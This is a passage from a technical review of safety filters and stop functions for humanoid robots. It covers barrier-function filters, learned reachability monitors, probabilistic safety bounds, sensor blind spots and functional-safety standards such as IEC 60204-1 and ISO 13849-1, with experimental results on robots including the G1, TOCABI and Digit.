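| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

TorqueTask cut total violations by 92%, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque-limit violations, which simple clipping would also prevent. It cut joint-speed violations by only a quarter, and FDTask increased them. In simulation, where the model matched the robot, both versions removed every violation. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that the observer's delay when a foot strikes the ground contributed to the violations that remained on the real robot.

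A Kinova Gen3 arm bolted to its base was an easier case. When the researchers changed the arm's starting posture, an unfiltered policy moved it past a joint limit and triggered a shutdown. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

In simulated stress tests on the humanoid, the filter protected the joints but did not improve the robot's balance. The researchers commanded a high walking speed and ended a trial if the robot fell, hit itself or exceeded a joint limit. Without the filter, 84% of trials ended at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision, after a median of 2.6 seconds. Clipping the torques made no difference. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall, after a median of 3.0 to 3.1 seconds. A policy that could exceed the joint limits without ending the trial stayed up for about as long as the filtered policy.

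On uneven ground, the program sometimes had no solution. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two responses. One applied torques that only slowed the joints, and the other returned to the unfiltered policy, with clipped torques, until a solution existed again. Neither was clearly better, and the robot typically lasted 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. Returning to the unfiltered policy also removes the position and collision limits when the constraints conflict. The researchers have no proof that a policy and its filter remain stable together.

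### Filtering during training and then removing the filter

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety filter mainly to train the policy. The filter corrects each unsafe command before the simulated robot carries it out, and the reward penalises the policy for needing the correction. On the real robot, the policy runs without the filter.

The method describes the robot with a reduced-order model, such as a point moving on a plane. If v is the commanded velocity, the barrier condition becomes a single inequality, aᵀv ≥ b, where a is the direction in which h grows fastest and b equals −αh. The closest safe command then has a direct formula:

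$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{\max(0,\;b-a^{\top}v)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

This is much cheaper than solving a program numerically in each of thousands of parallel simulations. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min(a^{\top}v-b,\,0)+e^{-\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1$$

Both parts are zero when the policy proposes a safe velocity. The first becomes more negative the further the proposal violates the condition. The second approaches −1 as the filter's correction grows, and σ sets how quickly.

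Yang and colleagues tested each ingredient on a point-like agent that had to reach a goal on a plane without hitting obstacles or walls. They counted successes in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter still on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

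Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% for the policy trained with both. The policy trained only with the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a policy with no safety training. Its unsafe commands had carried no penalty during training, because the filter always corrected them.

Most of the safety that remained after the researchers removed the filter seems to come from the reward, because the gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance. When they added random disturbances to the agent's motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so filtering during training appeared to help in that case.

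Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the G1's legs. One barrier function kept the robot away from cylindrical obstacles, and another kept the swinging foot from hitting the next stair. The real robot slowed down or changed course when an operator's command would have taken it into an obstacle. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier terms. These demonstrations show that the behaviour carries over to a real humanoid, but they were reported without success rates, so how much is lost by running without a filter is known only for the simple agent.

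One argument for leaving out a runtime filter is that humanoids have little computing power to spare. ConstrainedMimic runs fast on a small computer, which weakens this argument. A more serious argument is that the filter needs accurate estimates of the robot's state, since a filter with a wrong position estimate enforces the limit in the wrong place.

Removing the filter also makes rules harder to change. An engineer can add a new table to ConstrainedMimic by entering the table's position. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that learned its limits in training generally needs retraining for a new type of limit. Without the filter, nothing checks the policy's commands either.

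### When avoiding contact upsets balance

Suppose a person is 5 cm from the 70 kg robot and walking towards it at 0.6 m/s. With a gain of 5, the filter lets this distance shrink by at most 0.25 m/s, so the robot has to retreat at 0.35 m/s. If its whole body moves back at that speed, its capture point lies 0.106 m behind its centre of mass. Its heels are only 0.10 m behind its centre of mass, so even this small correction forces the robot to step backwards or fall.

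Choi and colleagues show mathematically that a barrier filter can keep the quantity it protects within limits while other parts of the state grow without bound, even if those parts would have remained stable without the filter. A filter that enforces only a collision condition can therefore keep a humanoid's hand away from an obstacle while the robot tips over.

ConstrainedMimic's torque filter treats collision avoidance as a constraint and balance as part of the cost. The most important term in the cost keeps the forces under the feet close to those the policy intended, followed by terms for the motion of the hands and any raised foot, and then for posture. The filter therefore selects a correction that avoids the collision while changing the foot forces little. If every such correction changes them a lot, the filter must still apply one, except to the extent that the slack variables allow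 it to violate the avoidance constraint. A designer can also add the centre-of-mass barrier, but the two constraints may then conflict, and the slack penalties determine which one is relaxed.

Sometimes the robot can resolve the conflict only by taking a step. When Morton and colleagues moved an obstacle towards a standing robot, the filter on the reference motion had no solution, because it assumed that feet on the ground stay in place. They added a simpler filter that treats the robot as a point moving across the floor. When this filter's condition becomes active, the filter sends a safe walking velocity to a planner, which supplies leg movements for the tracking policy. This works in most cases but offers no firm guarantee.

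Lee and colleagues use the opposite order of priority. Their whole-body controller runs after the filter, so if the contact limits of the feet conflict with keeping the hand out of the forbidden area, the contact limits prevail and the hand may enter. This protects the robot's footing but puts anyone next to it at risk.

Acc-CBF-QP has no balance constraint and relies on the policy to keep the robot upright. It stays close to the policy's torques or accelerations where it can, but the joint and collision limits take precedence whenever the quadratic program has a solution. In CBF-RL, training uses the reward to trade off avoidance against staying upright, and the finished network has no fixed priority between them that an engineer could inspect.

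A filter can also correct only the walking command. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter for a G1 that changes the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds and leaves balance to the controller supplied with the robot. That controller can then step normally, but a filter on these three speeds cannot stop an arm from hitting someone.

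#### Teaching the policy about its filter

Even a small correction can disrupt a tracking policy that has never encountered one. In a simulation by Mohnot and colleagues, a robot bent sharply forward and raised a knee after its torso filter became active. While it was recovering, its hand reached another limit, so the filter also altered the movements the policy was using to regain balance. The raised knee made the problem worse because the filter's calculation depends on which feet are on the ground.

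The policy and the filter can also counteract each other for as long as the reference motion leads into an obstacle. The filter holds the hand back, so the tracking error grows and the policy commands the hand forward again. In one test on a real G1, the reference motion took the hand through a ball. The robot shook violently and knocked the ball away, and an operator had to stop five of ten trials.

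The proposed remedy, CoFiT, trains the policy further with the ConstrainedMimic filter switched on. The policy receives the distance to the nearest limit, the rate of approach, the direction in which changing the command would help, and a short history of the filter's corrections. The reward penalises unsafe proposals, large corrections and the use of slack. The penalty on slack is necessary because the policy could otherwise reduce the filter's corrections by proposing commands so incompatible that the program relaxes the limit.

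In simulation, CoFiT reduced the time in violation by 91% for TWIST2 and 21% for SONIC compared with training that used the filter alone. On the real robot with TWIST2, it reduced that time by 83% against the baseline, and all ten trials ran without an operator stop. This is encouraging after five failures in ten, but a system that fails one time in ten would also complete ten trials without a failure about a third of the time. Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee, and they do not expect the policy to get around an obstacle that completely blocks its path.

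#### Falling away from a person

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, put avoidance first even if the robot falls. Their starting point is that an acceptable position is not enough: a robot close to a person may already be moving in a way that its motors can no longer correct. A network called the safety critic therefore estimates, for each possible command, the worst violation Q that will follow if the robot afterwards does its best to avoid one. A second network acts as the filter and learns to choose a command u that minimises

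$$\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2+\lambda\max(0,\;Q(x,u)+\delta)$$

where δ is a safety margin. During training, λ rises to a large value. If a safe command exists, the filter aims for the closest one to the policy's proposal. If none exists, the second term dominates and the filter aims for the command with the least predicted harm, so it needs no separate recovery mode.

In simulated walking tests, the filtered humanoid achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from boxes representing a person, protecting its head and hands. It was not explicitly rewarded for falling in that direction. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the policies on a real G1.

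This ranking suits a robot working beside people better than a ranking that puts the robot's footing above everything else. However, the filter is a learned approximation, and Zhang and colleagues describe its condition as a practical estimate of safety, without a formal certificate. A designer can specify the harm the robot should avoid, but still has to test whether the network has learned to avoid it.

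## Guarantees when the robot and its surroundings are uncertain

A proof that a filter keeps a robot safe shows that the robot's state never leaves the safe set if the robot moves as its model predicts. A real robot departs from its model in many small ways, so the proof can be correct and still not apply to it. This is why ConstrainedMimic's torque filter let a real hand slightly cross a limit that it had enforced in simulation.

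Engineers can account for the mismatch between the model and reality by assuming a maximum error and calculating how far past the safety limit it could push the robot. They can also measure how large the errors usually are and calculate the probability that the robot crosses the limit. Researchers have tried both methods on humanoids, and both depend on assumptions that engineers have to check on the real robot.

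### A bounded error and a larger safe set

Suppose a filter with a gain of 5 per second is meant to keep a hand above a height limit, but the arm can sink up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded. When the hand reaches the limit, the filter commands a vertical speed of zero, but the hand can keep sinking at 0.1 m/s. Below the limit, the filter commands an upward speed that increases as the hand sinks and cancels the error at a depth of 2 cm. The hand can therefore leave the safe set, but it stays inside a larger set that extends 2 cm below the limit.

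A safe set is input-to-state safe if the robot never leaves a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the size of the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) developed barrier functions for this property in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*.

Lee and colleagues built the idea into the filter on TOCABI. Their model assumes that each joint takes on its commanded speed at once, and it treats every departure from this as a disturbance d:

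$$\dot q = v + d$$

The filter then enforces the barrier condition with an extra term:

$$\nabla h^{\top} v \;\ge\; -\alpha h + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇h describes how strongly each joint's motion changes h, and the designer chooses ε. A smaller ε makes the filter more cautious. If the disturbance never exceeds a size D, then

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha h + \frac{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}{\varepsilon} - \lVert\nabla h\rVert D \;\ge\; -\alpha h - \frac{\varepsilon D^2}{4}$$

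The second inequality holds for any gradient, because the sum of the two middle terms is smallest when ‖∇h‖ equals εD/2. If the robot starts inside the safe set, h therefore never falls below −εD²/(4α).

For the hand above its height limit, the gradient is 1, so the extra term lowers the permitted approach speed by 1/ε. With an ε of 10, the reduction is 0.1 m/s, which cancels the error, but a hand that follows its commands perfectly then stops 2 cm above the limit. With an ε of 50, the reduction is only 0.02 m/s, and the hand can sink 1.6 cm below the limit.

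Engineers need to know D to calculate a distance from the formula. Lee and colleagues treat D as unknown and tune α and ε by starting with small values and raising them until the robot performs well enough. The theorem then shows that the violation is bounded if the disturbance is bounded, and engineers have to find out by experiment whether the bound on the violation is small enough.

#### Tests on TOCABI

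Lee and colleagues tested walking only in simulation. They made every part of the simulated robot 20% heavier than in the controller's model and had the robot step sideways so that its feet would collide. The feet overlapped by more than 3 cm without the filter and stayed apart with it.

In another simulation, both hands followed circles that passed through the torso. An ordinary barrier filter, without the extra term, prevented about half of the collisions at every gain tested. With an ε of 10, the new filter prevented all of them at gains up to 30 per second. At gains of 35 and above, its commands became jittery near the limit and some collisions returned. Some also returned with a larger ε.

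In the real robot's one-legged reaching test, the zero-moment point stayed inside the standing foot while the filter limited the reach of the hands.

In the teleoperation test, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used the robot to move two paper cups into a basket on the far side of a box. Visual markers gave the software the box's position. With an ε of 30, the operator steered the hand towards the box four times, and the filter kept it clear each time. With an ε of 50, the hand violated the limit in all three attempts, and the spheres representing the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. The same theorem applies to both settings, and four attempts are too few to show that the filter is reliable with an ε of 30.

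Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still fall if the controller misjudges the terrain or the friction, because their barrier functions cover only joint limits, collisions and reach. A fall also undermines the assumption that the disturbance is small and bounded. Once the capture point is out of reach, the gap between commanded and actual motion grows until the robot hits the ground. A disturbance bound D large enough to include that gap makes the enlarged set too big to protect anyone.

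### SHIELD and the probability of leaving the safe set

A worst-case analysis treats the largest error as if it could occur at every step. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, instead estimate how the errors are distributed. Their filter sits above a learned walking controller and changes only the commanded walking velocity. It describes the robot as a point with a heading, moving on a plane:

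$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,(u_k + d_k)$$

Here x is the position and heading, u the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds, Δt the length of a time step, and d the tracking error.

The researchers let a Unitree G1 walk without obstacles for about six minutes with each of two controllers and recorded how its motion differed from the commands. They then trained a network that takes the last four states and commands and generates samples of the error likely to come next. The average of these samples corrects the command, so that a robot that tends to drift left receives a command slightly to the right. Their spread enters the safety condition, which has to hold on average:

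$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_{k+1})\big] \;\ge\; \alpha\,h(x_k), \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

A larger α here makes the filter more cautious, whereas a larger gain in a continuous-time barrier function lets the robot approach an obstacle faster. An α of 0.99 lets the margin h shrink by 1% per step on average, and an α of 0.5 lets it halve. At 100 steps a second, an α of 0.99 corresponds to a continuous-time gain of about 1 per second.

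#### Calculating the bound

Because the condition holds only on average, an unlucky series of errors can still take the robot out of the safe set. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, derived the limit on this probability that SHIELD uses. It needs two assumptions. The variance of h from one step to the next must not exceed σ², and h must never come out more than δ below its expected value. The probability of leaving the safe set at any point within K steps is then at most

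$$P \;\le\; e^{m/\delta}\left(\frac{\sigma^2K}{\lambda}\right)^{\lambda/\delta^2},\qquad m=\alpha^K h(x_0),\qquad \lambda=m\delta+\sigma^2K$$

Take an initial margin h(x₀) of 1, a step bound δ of 0.5, a standard deviation σ of 0.05 and an α of 0.99. With the scaling in SHIELD's simulation, a margin of 1 is a clearance of 21 cm, the standard deviation is about 1 cm, and the largest single shortfall is about 11 cm. Over 10 steps, m is 0.904 and λ is 0.477, so the bound is

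$$e^{1.81}\times 0.0524^{\,1.91}\approx 0.022$$

or about 2%. It rises to 9% over 20 steps, 41% over 50 and 80% over 100. Random errors accumulate, and the filter lets the average margin shrink at the same time. With an α of 0.999, which nearly stops the shrinking, the bound over 100 steps is 34%.

A guarantee over 100 steps covers one second in SHIELD's simulation, but 33 seconds in a simulation by Cosner and colleagues in which each step is a footstep. Both are much weaker assurances than the ratings for protective hardware, which allow less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

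The worst-case approach gives an even weaker guarantee with these numbers. It ensures only that h never drops below −δ/(1 − α), which is −50, when the limit is zero. Cosner and colleagues also note that the true probability can be well below the upper bound.

Guaranteeing safety for all time may be impossible. Cosner and colleagues describe a system that must stay between −1 and 1 while a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it at each step. Even the best controller has a more than 30% chance of failing at each step, so the chance of lasting ten steps is about 2%.

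SHIELD calculates the α needed to achieve a chosen risk, such as 2%, and recalculates it after every K steps. Adding up the risks of successive K-step periods gives a bound for a longer run. Ten periods at 2.2% each add up to 22%, which is better than the 80% from a single calculation, but each period has to start with enough margin. With the same error sizes and a starting margin of 0.1, the ten-step bound is 88% even when α equals 1, which does not allow the average margin to shrink at all. The calculation therefore cannot guarantee a low risk when the robot is already close to an obstacle.

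#### What happened on the G1

The G1 in these tests was 1.32 m tall and weighed about 40 kg. A laser scanner (LiDAR) located the obstacles, which the software modelled as cylinders with a radius of 0.3 m. The filter kept a further 0.38 m between each cylinder and the robot's centre of mass, and corrected the walking command 100 times a second.

The robot was first given a planned path around a single obstacle, but it strayed from the path and hit the obstacle. With an ordinary discrete-time barrier filter, which ignored tracking errors, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. A shorter paper, *Towards Dynamical Safety on Humanoids with Stochastic Controllers with SHIELD*, reports that the slow, overcautious runs used an α of 0.99. With SHIELD, the robot got past without contact, and it behaved similarly among several obstacles. Outdoors, an operator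 steered the robot straight towards people or left it standing while they approached, and SHIELD moved it away.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many times they ran these tests or how many runs failed, so the experiments show that the filter can work but do not test the probability. Their proof covers only one obstacle at a time. The network updated its estimate of the errors every 1.2 seconds, during which a robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers 0.6 m.

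In simulation, over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, the violation rate stayed well below the chosen risk. However, that rate was the share of individual steps in violation, while the bound concerns the share of ten-step periods that contain at least one violation. The first share can never be larger than the second, so this comparison makes the filter look safer.

### Reachability analysis

A designer who uses a barrier function proposes a safe set and then has to show that the robot can stay in it. Reachability analysis calculates the largest such set. It starts from the failure states, such as a hand touching a table, and works backwards to every state from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding them, whatever it does. The result is a value V for each state:

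$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

Here f gives the next state. V is the smaller of the current margin and the largest future margin the robot can guarantee under the worst disturbance. If V is positive, some sequence of commands keeps the robot safe.

For the hand that can brake at 6 m/s², this gives the same speed limit as the barrier function that includes the braking distance, 1.55 m/s at 0.2 m from the table. If a disturbance can reduce the braking to 5 m/s², the limit falls to 1.41 m/s. Calculating how many steps a robot needs to stop also works backwards in this way.

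The standard method computes V on a grid. With ten values for each variable, the hand's distance and speed need 100 grid points, and six variables need a million. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, describe the G1 with 69 variables, which would need 10⁶⁹ points. Researchers therefore train networks to approximate V from simulated motion. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that training a barrier function as a network usually enforces the safety conditions only at sampled states, so a guarantee needs separate verification. A learned V is also trained only on sampled states, so it needs separate verification too.

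A worst-case calculation would also be of little use for a humanoid's balance. According to Feng and colleagues, several worst-case disturbances together easily overpower the robot, so almost no state counts as safe. They instead trained a network to predict whether a particular balancing policy would, on average, bring the robot to a standstill within three seconds. When the predicted outcome is poor or the prediction is very uncertain, the software switches from the walking policy to the balancing policy.

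In simulation, with pushes lasting up to 0.3 s, this reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9% of trials. With a walking policy given deliberately degraded sensor readings, falls dropped from 47.8% to 20.8%. Under the hardest pushes, a confident prediction of a fall came on average 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground. The researchers only demonstrated the system on the real G1. They state that the learned values are uncalibrated, so a predicted failure probability of 10% need not mean that one robot in ten falls.

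### What each guarantee covers and assumes

| Guarantee | What it covers | What has to be true | Use on a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance under an exact model | The robot never leaves the safe set | The model is exact, and a permitted command that the motors can carry out always exists | ConstrainedMimic, as long as it uses no slack |
| Bounded disturbance | The robot never leaves a somewhat larger set | The error never exceeds a fixed size, which must be known to calculate the larger set | Lee and colleagues' filter on TOCABI |
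| Probability over a finite horizon | The chance of leaving the safe set within K steps stays below a stated number | The average error is correct, and its variance and largest shortfall stay within set limits | SHIELD on the G1 |
| Reachability analysis | Shows from which states the robot can still avoid failure | The model and the range of disturbances are correct, and the calculation is exact | Only learned approximations, which lose the guarantee |

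A guarantee lower in the table is not necessarily stronger. For example, an exact reachability calculation that uses the wrong friction value can mislead an engineer more than a simple barrier function with a generous margin.

### Gaps that these guarantees share

#### A person the sensors miss

The filter calculates h from the obstacles in the software's map. If the sensors miss a person, h stays large and the filter passes the command unchanged. The proof still holds for the mapped surroundings, but it does not cover the missing person.

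Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, compared sensors for a learned reachability filter on a G1. Li placed a bin in the robot's path in ten arrangements. With only a camera, the robot hit the bin in five of them, even after further training on 157 recorded walks of the real robot. With LiDAR, alone or combined with the camera, it hit the bin in one.

LiDAR has blind areas too. The scanner on Li's robot covers all horizontal directions, but only from 7° above the horizontal to 52° below it. If it sits 1.2 m above the floor, it detects nothing higher than about 1.32 m at a distance of 1 m. At that distance, it can detect a worker's chest but misses the worker's head, or a hand reaching down from a shelf. It also misses the floor within about 0.9 m of the robot, where someone might be kneeling to pick up a tool.

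Even a person the sensors detect may move unexpectedly. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) handles uncertain human behaviour, but its guarantee assumes a fixed limit on the difference between the predicted and true barrier conditions. If someone trips towards the robot, that difference can exceed a limit based on ordinary walking. For four-legged robots, *SafeMind* (2026) describes its probability formula as a target, not an unconditional guarantee, because foot impacts and gaps in perception can disturb the model behind it.

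#### Errors that change after the measurements

SHIELD's bound depends on errors recorded during six minutes of walking. An error that occurs once an hour on average has about a 90% chance of not appearing in that recording. The floor, the battery and the load can also change after the recording. If the standard deviation in the worked example doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the correct ten-step bound rises from 2% to 14%, but the software continues to report 2% until someone measures the errors again.

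The filter can itself cause such a change. The researchers collected their data without obstacles, but near an obstacle the filter makes the robot slow down and sidestep. The robot's tracking errors may be different during these manoeuvres, which matter most for safety.

Conformal prediction, another common method, has the same difficulty. It uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. Given 99 recorded errors, the next one exceeds the 95th smallest at most 5% of the time, if it arises in the same way as the others. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that many control methods of this kind therefore do not apply when the distribution shifts. Its method calculates how far a change of controller can shift the distribution and widens the limit accordingly. This covers shifts caused by the controller, but not those caused by changes in the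 surroundings, such as a newly polished floor.

Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a learned safety value can lose between simulation and a real G1. They pushed the robot to test its balance and threw balls at it to test collision avoidance. Of the states that led to a loss of balance, the network misclassified 0.21% as safe in simulation and 20% on the real robot. For collisions, the figure rose from 6% to 31%, even though an external camera system tracked the ball. A better training method would not have closed the gap, since a network trained directly on the final outcome of each simulated run also misclassified 20% of the real states in the balance test.

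#### A hazard nobody wrote down

A guarantee covers only the quantity h that the designer chose. SHIELD's h measures the distance from the robot's centre of mass to a cylinder. If the robot stretches an arm more than 0.38 m ahead of its centre of mass, the hand can touch the cylinder while the filter's margin is still positive. h also stays the same if the hand holds a knife or a pan of hot oil. A designer can add a barrier function for each case they think of, but each new condition makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all.

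#### A safe position on the floor and a falling robot

SHIELD's model contains the robot's position and heading but not its height or tilt, so a robot lying on its side counts as safe if it is far enough from the obstacles. Yang and colleagues justify their assumption that δ has a limit by arguing that a falling robot can end up only a certain distance from where it should be. This argument supports the mathematics but does not protect a person the robot falls on.

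The filter allows the centre of a person's body to be 0.68 m from the robot's centre of mass. A robot 1.32 m tall that falls in that direction hits them. An overall guarantee would therefore have to include the probability of a fall, which engineers could add to the probability of a collision to get an upper limit on the chance that either occurs. Feng and colleagues' monitor predicts falls, but its values are uncalibrated, so it does not yet provide the probability of a fall.

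## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A safety filter corrects a robot that is otherwise working. A stop function is used when people no longer trust the robot to continue, because someone has stepped into its path, a sensor has failed or the policy is doing something nobody can explain. A humanoid falls without power, so its designers must decide when to cut the power and what posture the robot should reach first.

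### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

| Stop | The motors | Humanoid standing still | Humanoid in mid-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Lose power at once | Collapses, unless brakes lock its joints | Usually falls, even with brakes |
| Category 1 | Bring the machine to rest, then lose power | Stays up only if it first reaches a posture it can hold without power | Can finish the step, but then needs such a posture too |
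| Category 2 | Bring the machine to rest and stay powered | Keeps balancing on the spot | Can finish the step and then balance |

The standard permits Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop but not Category 2, since a motor under power can start moving again.

After a Category 0 stop, the robot falls too fast for anyone to react. An object dropped from 0.9 m, the height of the centre of mass in the earlier examples, hits the floor in 0.43 s, and gear friction slows a collapsing robot only somewhat.

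A walking robot takes longer to make a controlled stop than a wheeled one. When the 70 kg robot walks at 1 m/s and its centre of mass passes over its ankle, its capture point is 0.30 m ahead, twice as far as its toes reach, so it cannot simply freeze. It needs another step of 0.3 s, or two steps if it was walking at 1.5 m/s, and then has to lose its remaining speed. Losing 95% of that speed takes another 0.9 s if it keeps its centre of pressure on the capture point. It can brake harder by pressing further out with its toes, but this reduces its balance margin. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that too abrupt a halt can make the robot fall.

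Machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a balancing humanoid that loses power is not. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. They brought a Unitree G1 to a balanced standstill and tentatively likened this to a Category 1 stop, but left the classification open because it depends on whether and when the power goes off. While the robot stands under power, the stop seems to fit the definition of Category 2 better, and Category 2 is not allowed for an emergency stop.

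### Functional safety and Performance Levels

Functional safety engineers usually divide a protective function into detection, evaluation and reaction. On a conventional machine, a worker presses a stop button, a safety PLC evaluates the signal, and two heavy-duty switches called contactors cut the power.

The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act.

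| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A fleet of 500 robots that each work 20 hours a day runs for 3.65 million hours a year. If their stop function meets Performance Level d (PLd), the fleet will have between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures of that function a year. Such a failure hurts someone only if the function is needed before anybody notices the fault.

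Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the lifetimes of the components, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects automatically, and how the parts back each other up. They also check that a single cause, such as overheating, is unlikely to disable both halves of a duplicated system. A safety PLC typically runs its program on two processors, compares the results, and triggers a stop if they differ.

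Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop, in which the rates of the three parts simply add up:

$$\underbrace{0.91\times10^{-9}}_{\text{detection}}+\underbrace{5.00\times10^{-9}}_{\text{evaluation}}+\underbrace{1.45\times10^{-9}}_{\text{two contactors}}\approx 7.4\times10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

This comfortably meets Performance Level e. Their own test cell for the G1 used similar certified equipment, with a light curtain (a row of light beams across the open side of the cell) for detection and a safety PLC for evaluation. But the PLC sent a wireless message instead of opening contactors. A program on the robot's ordinary computer received the message and told the balance controller to stand still.

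Nobody knows the balance controller's failure rate. If it failed once in 10,000 hours, it would add 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, about 17,000 times as much as detection and evaluation together, and the complete function would miss even Performance Level a. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no Performance Level for the whole system.

### Digit from remote stop to safety PLC

Agility Robotics ran into this problem with its robot Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the only functional safety feature on the third generation of Digit was a remote stop button. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with this controller broke down, Digit fell.

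Protective systems normally shut a machine down when a regular signal from its controller stops, because a broken cable might otherwise disable the stop button without anyone noticing. A robot arm loses some production time when this happens, but Digit fell when a communication fault triggered the shutdown.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics presented a version of its robot Digit with an onboard safety PLC, whose functions met PLd, and a Category 1 stop. In this stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company also added a stop button on the robot's body, another on a wireless pendant, and a protocol that carries safety signals over the robot's internal network. A lost connection now also led to a controlled stop.

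Agility Robotics says the safety PLC was there to intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. It also says the PLC was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and that every Digit in the field has worked behind physical barriers. The barriers take up a lot of floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, argued that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

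### Can a stop override the software it depends on?

The PLd rating measures how reliably the safety PLC will order a stop and, if necessary, cut the power. Between those two events, the balance controller has to bring the robot to rest, and on Digit this controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning. The stop's dependence on this controller matters more for some faults than for others.

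| What has gone wrong | What a controlled stop can do |
|---|---|
| The task policy swings an arm towards someone | The balance controller ignores the policy and brings the robot to rest |
| The wireless link is down | The robot notices the silence and stops by itself |
| The balance controller or its computer has failed | The PLC can order a stop, but nothing carries it out |
| A leg motor has failed | The balance controller may be unable to reach a stable posture |

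A Category 1 stop protects against errors in the layers above the balance controller, such as the task policy, but offers little protection if the balance controller itself fails. In that case, the PLC can only leave the power on while the robot moves unpredictably, or cut the power and let the robot fall. Many machines use a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving. On a humanoid, a short delay may interrupt a recovery that would have succeeded, while a long one gives a faulty robot more time to move.

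Ding and colleagues tested how a G1 responds to a lost link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting the wired connection and stopping the PLC, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s in all twelve trials. Falling when the link is lost, as Digit used to, is evidently avoidable, although twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. The robot's own computer was working in every trial, so these tests do not cover the harder case in which that computer fails.

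Operating experience cannot soon provide the missing evidence either. Digit robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if none had ever fallen, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that their rate of falls was below 3/65,000, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of Performance Level a. Showing PLd this way would take three million hours without a fall, all with the same software.

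### When a humanoid can still stop

Someone may press the stop button at any moment, including the worst one. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked from which states a humanoid can stop safely. They define a state's stoppability as a probability:

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x)=\Pr\big(\text{the robot reaches its resting posture in time, without a fall or collision}\mid \text{stop triggered in } x\big)$$

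The probability depends on both the robot's state and the stopping software. In this case, that software was a separate policy that brought a G1 into an upright stance with its arms in a set position. The robot's task was to carry an object from a conveyor cart to another place and put it down.

The researchers recorded the robot doing this task, copied individual moments into a simulator, triggered the stop there and noted the outcome. When they sampled moments evenly from simulated runs, the stop failed in about 28% of them. In most of these failures, the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but its upper body hit something on its way to the resting posture because the stopping policy had no information about the surroundings. If a person is leaning over the same conveyor, the stopping movement could hit them. A stop for use near people may therefore need its own collision filter,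 or a rule that the arms stay where they are.

Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed, so that it could trigger one before the robot entered a state from which stopping would fail. They concentrated the training data on moments that earlier versions of the network had misclassified. In simulation, the final network correctly classified 87.9% of the states from which a stop would fail and 94.3% of those from which it would succeed. Evenly spaced sampling gave similar accuracy but needed 71% more data.

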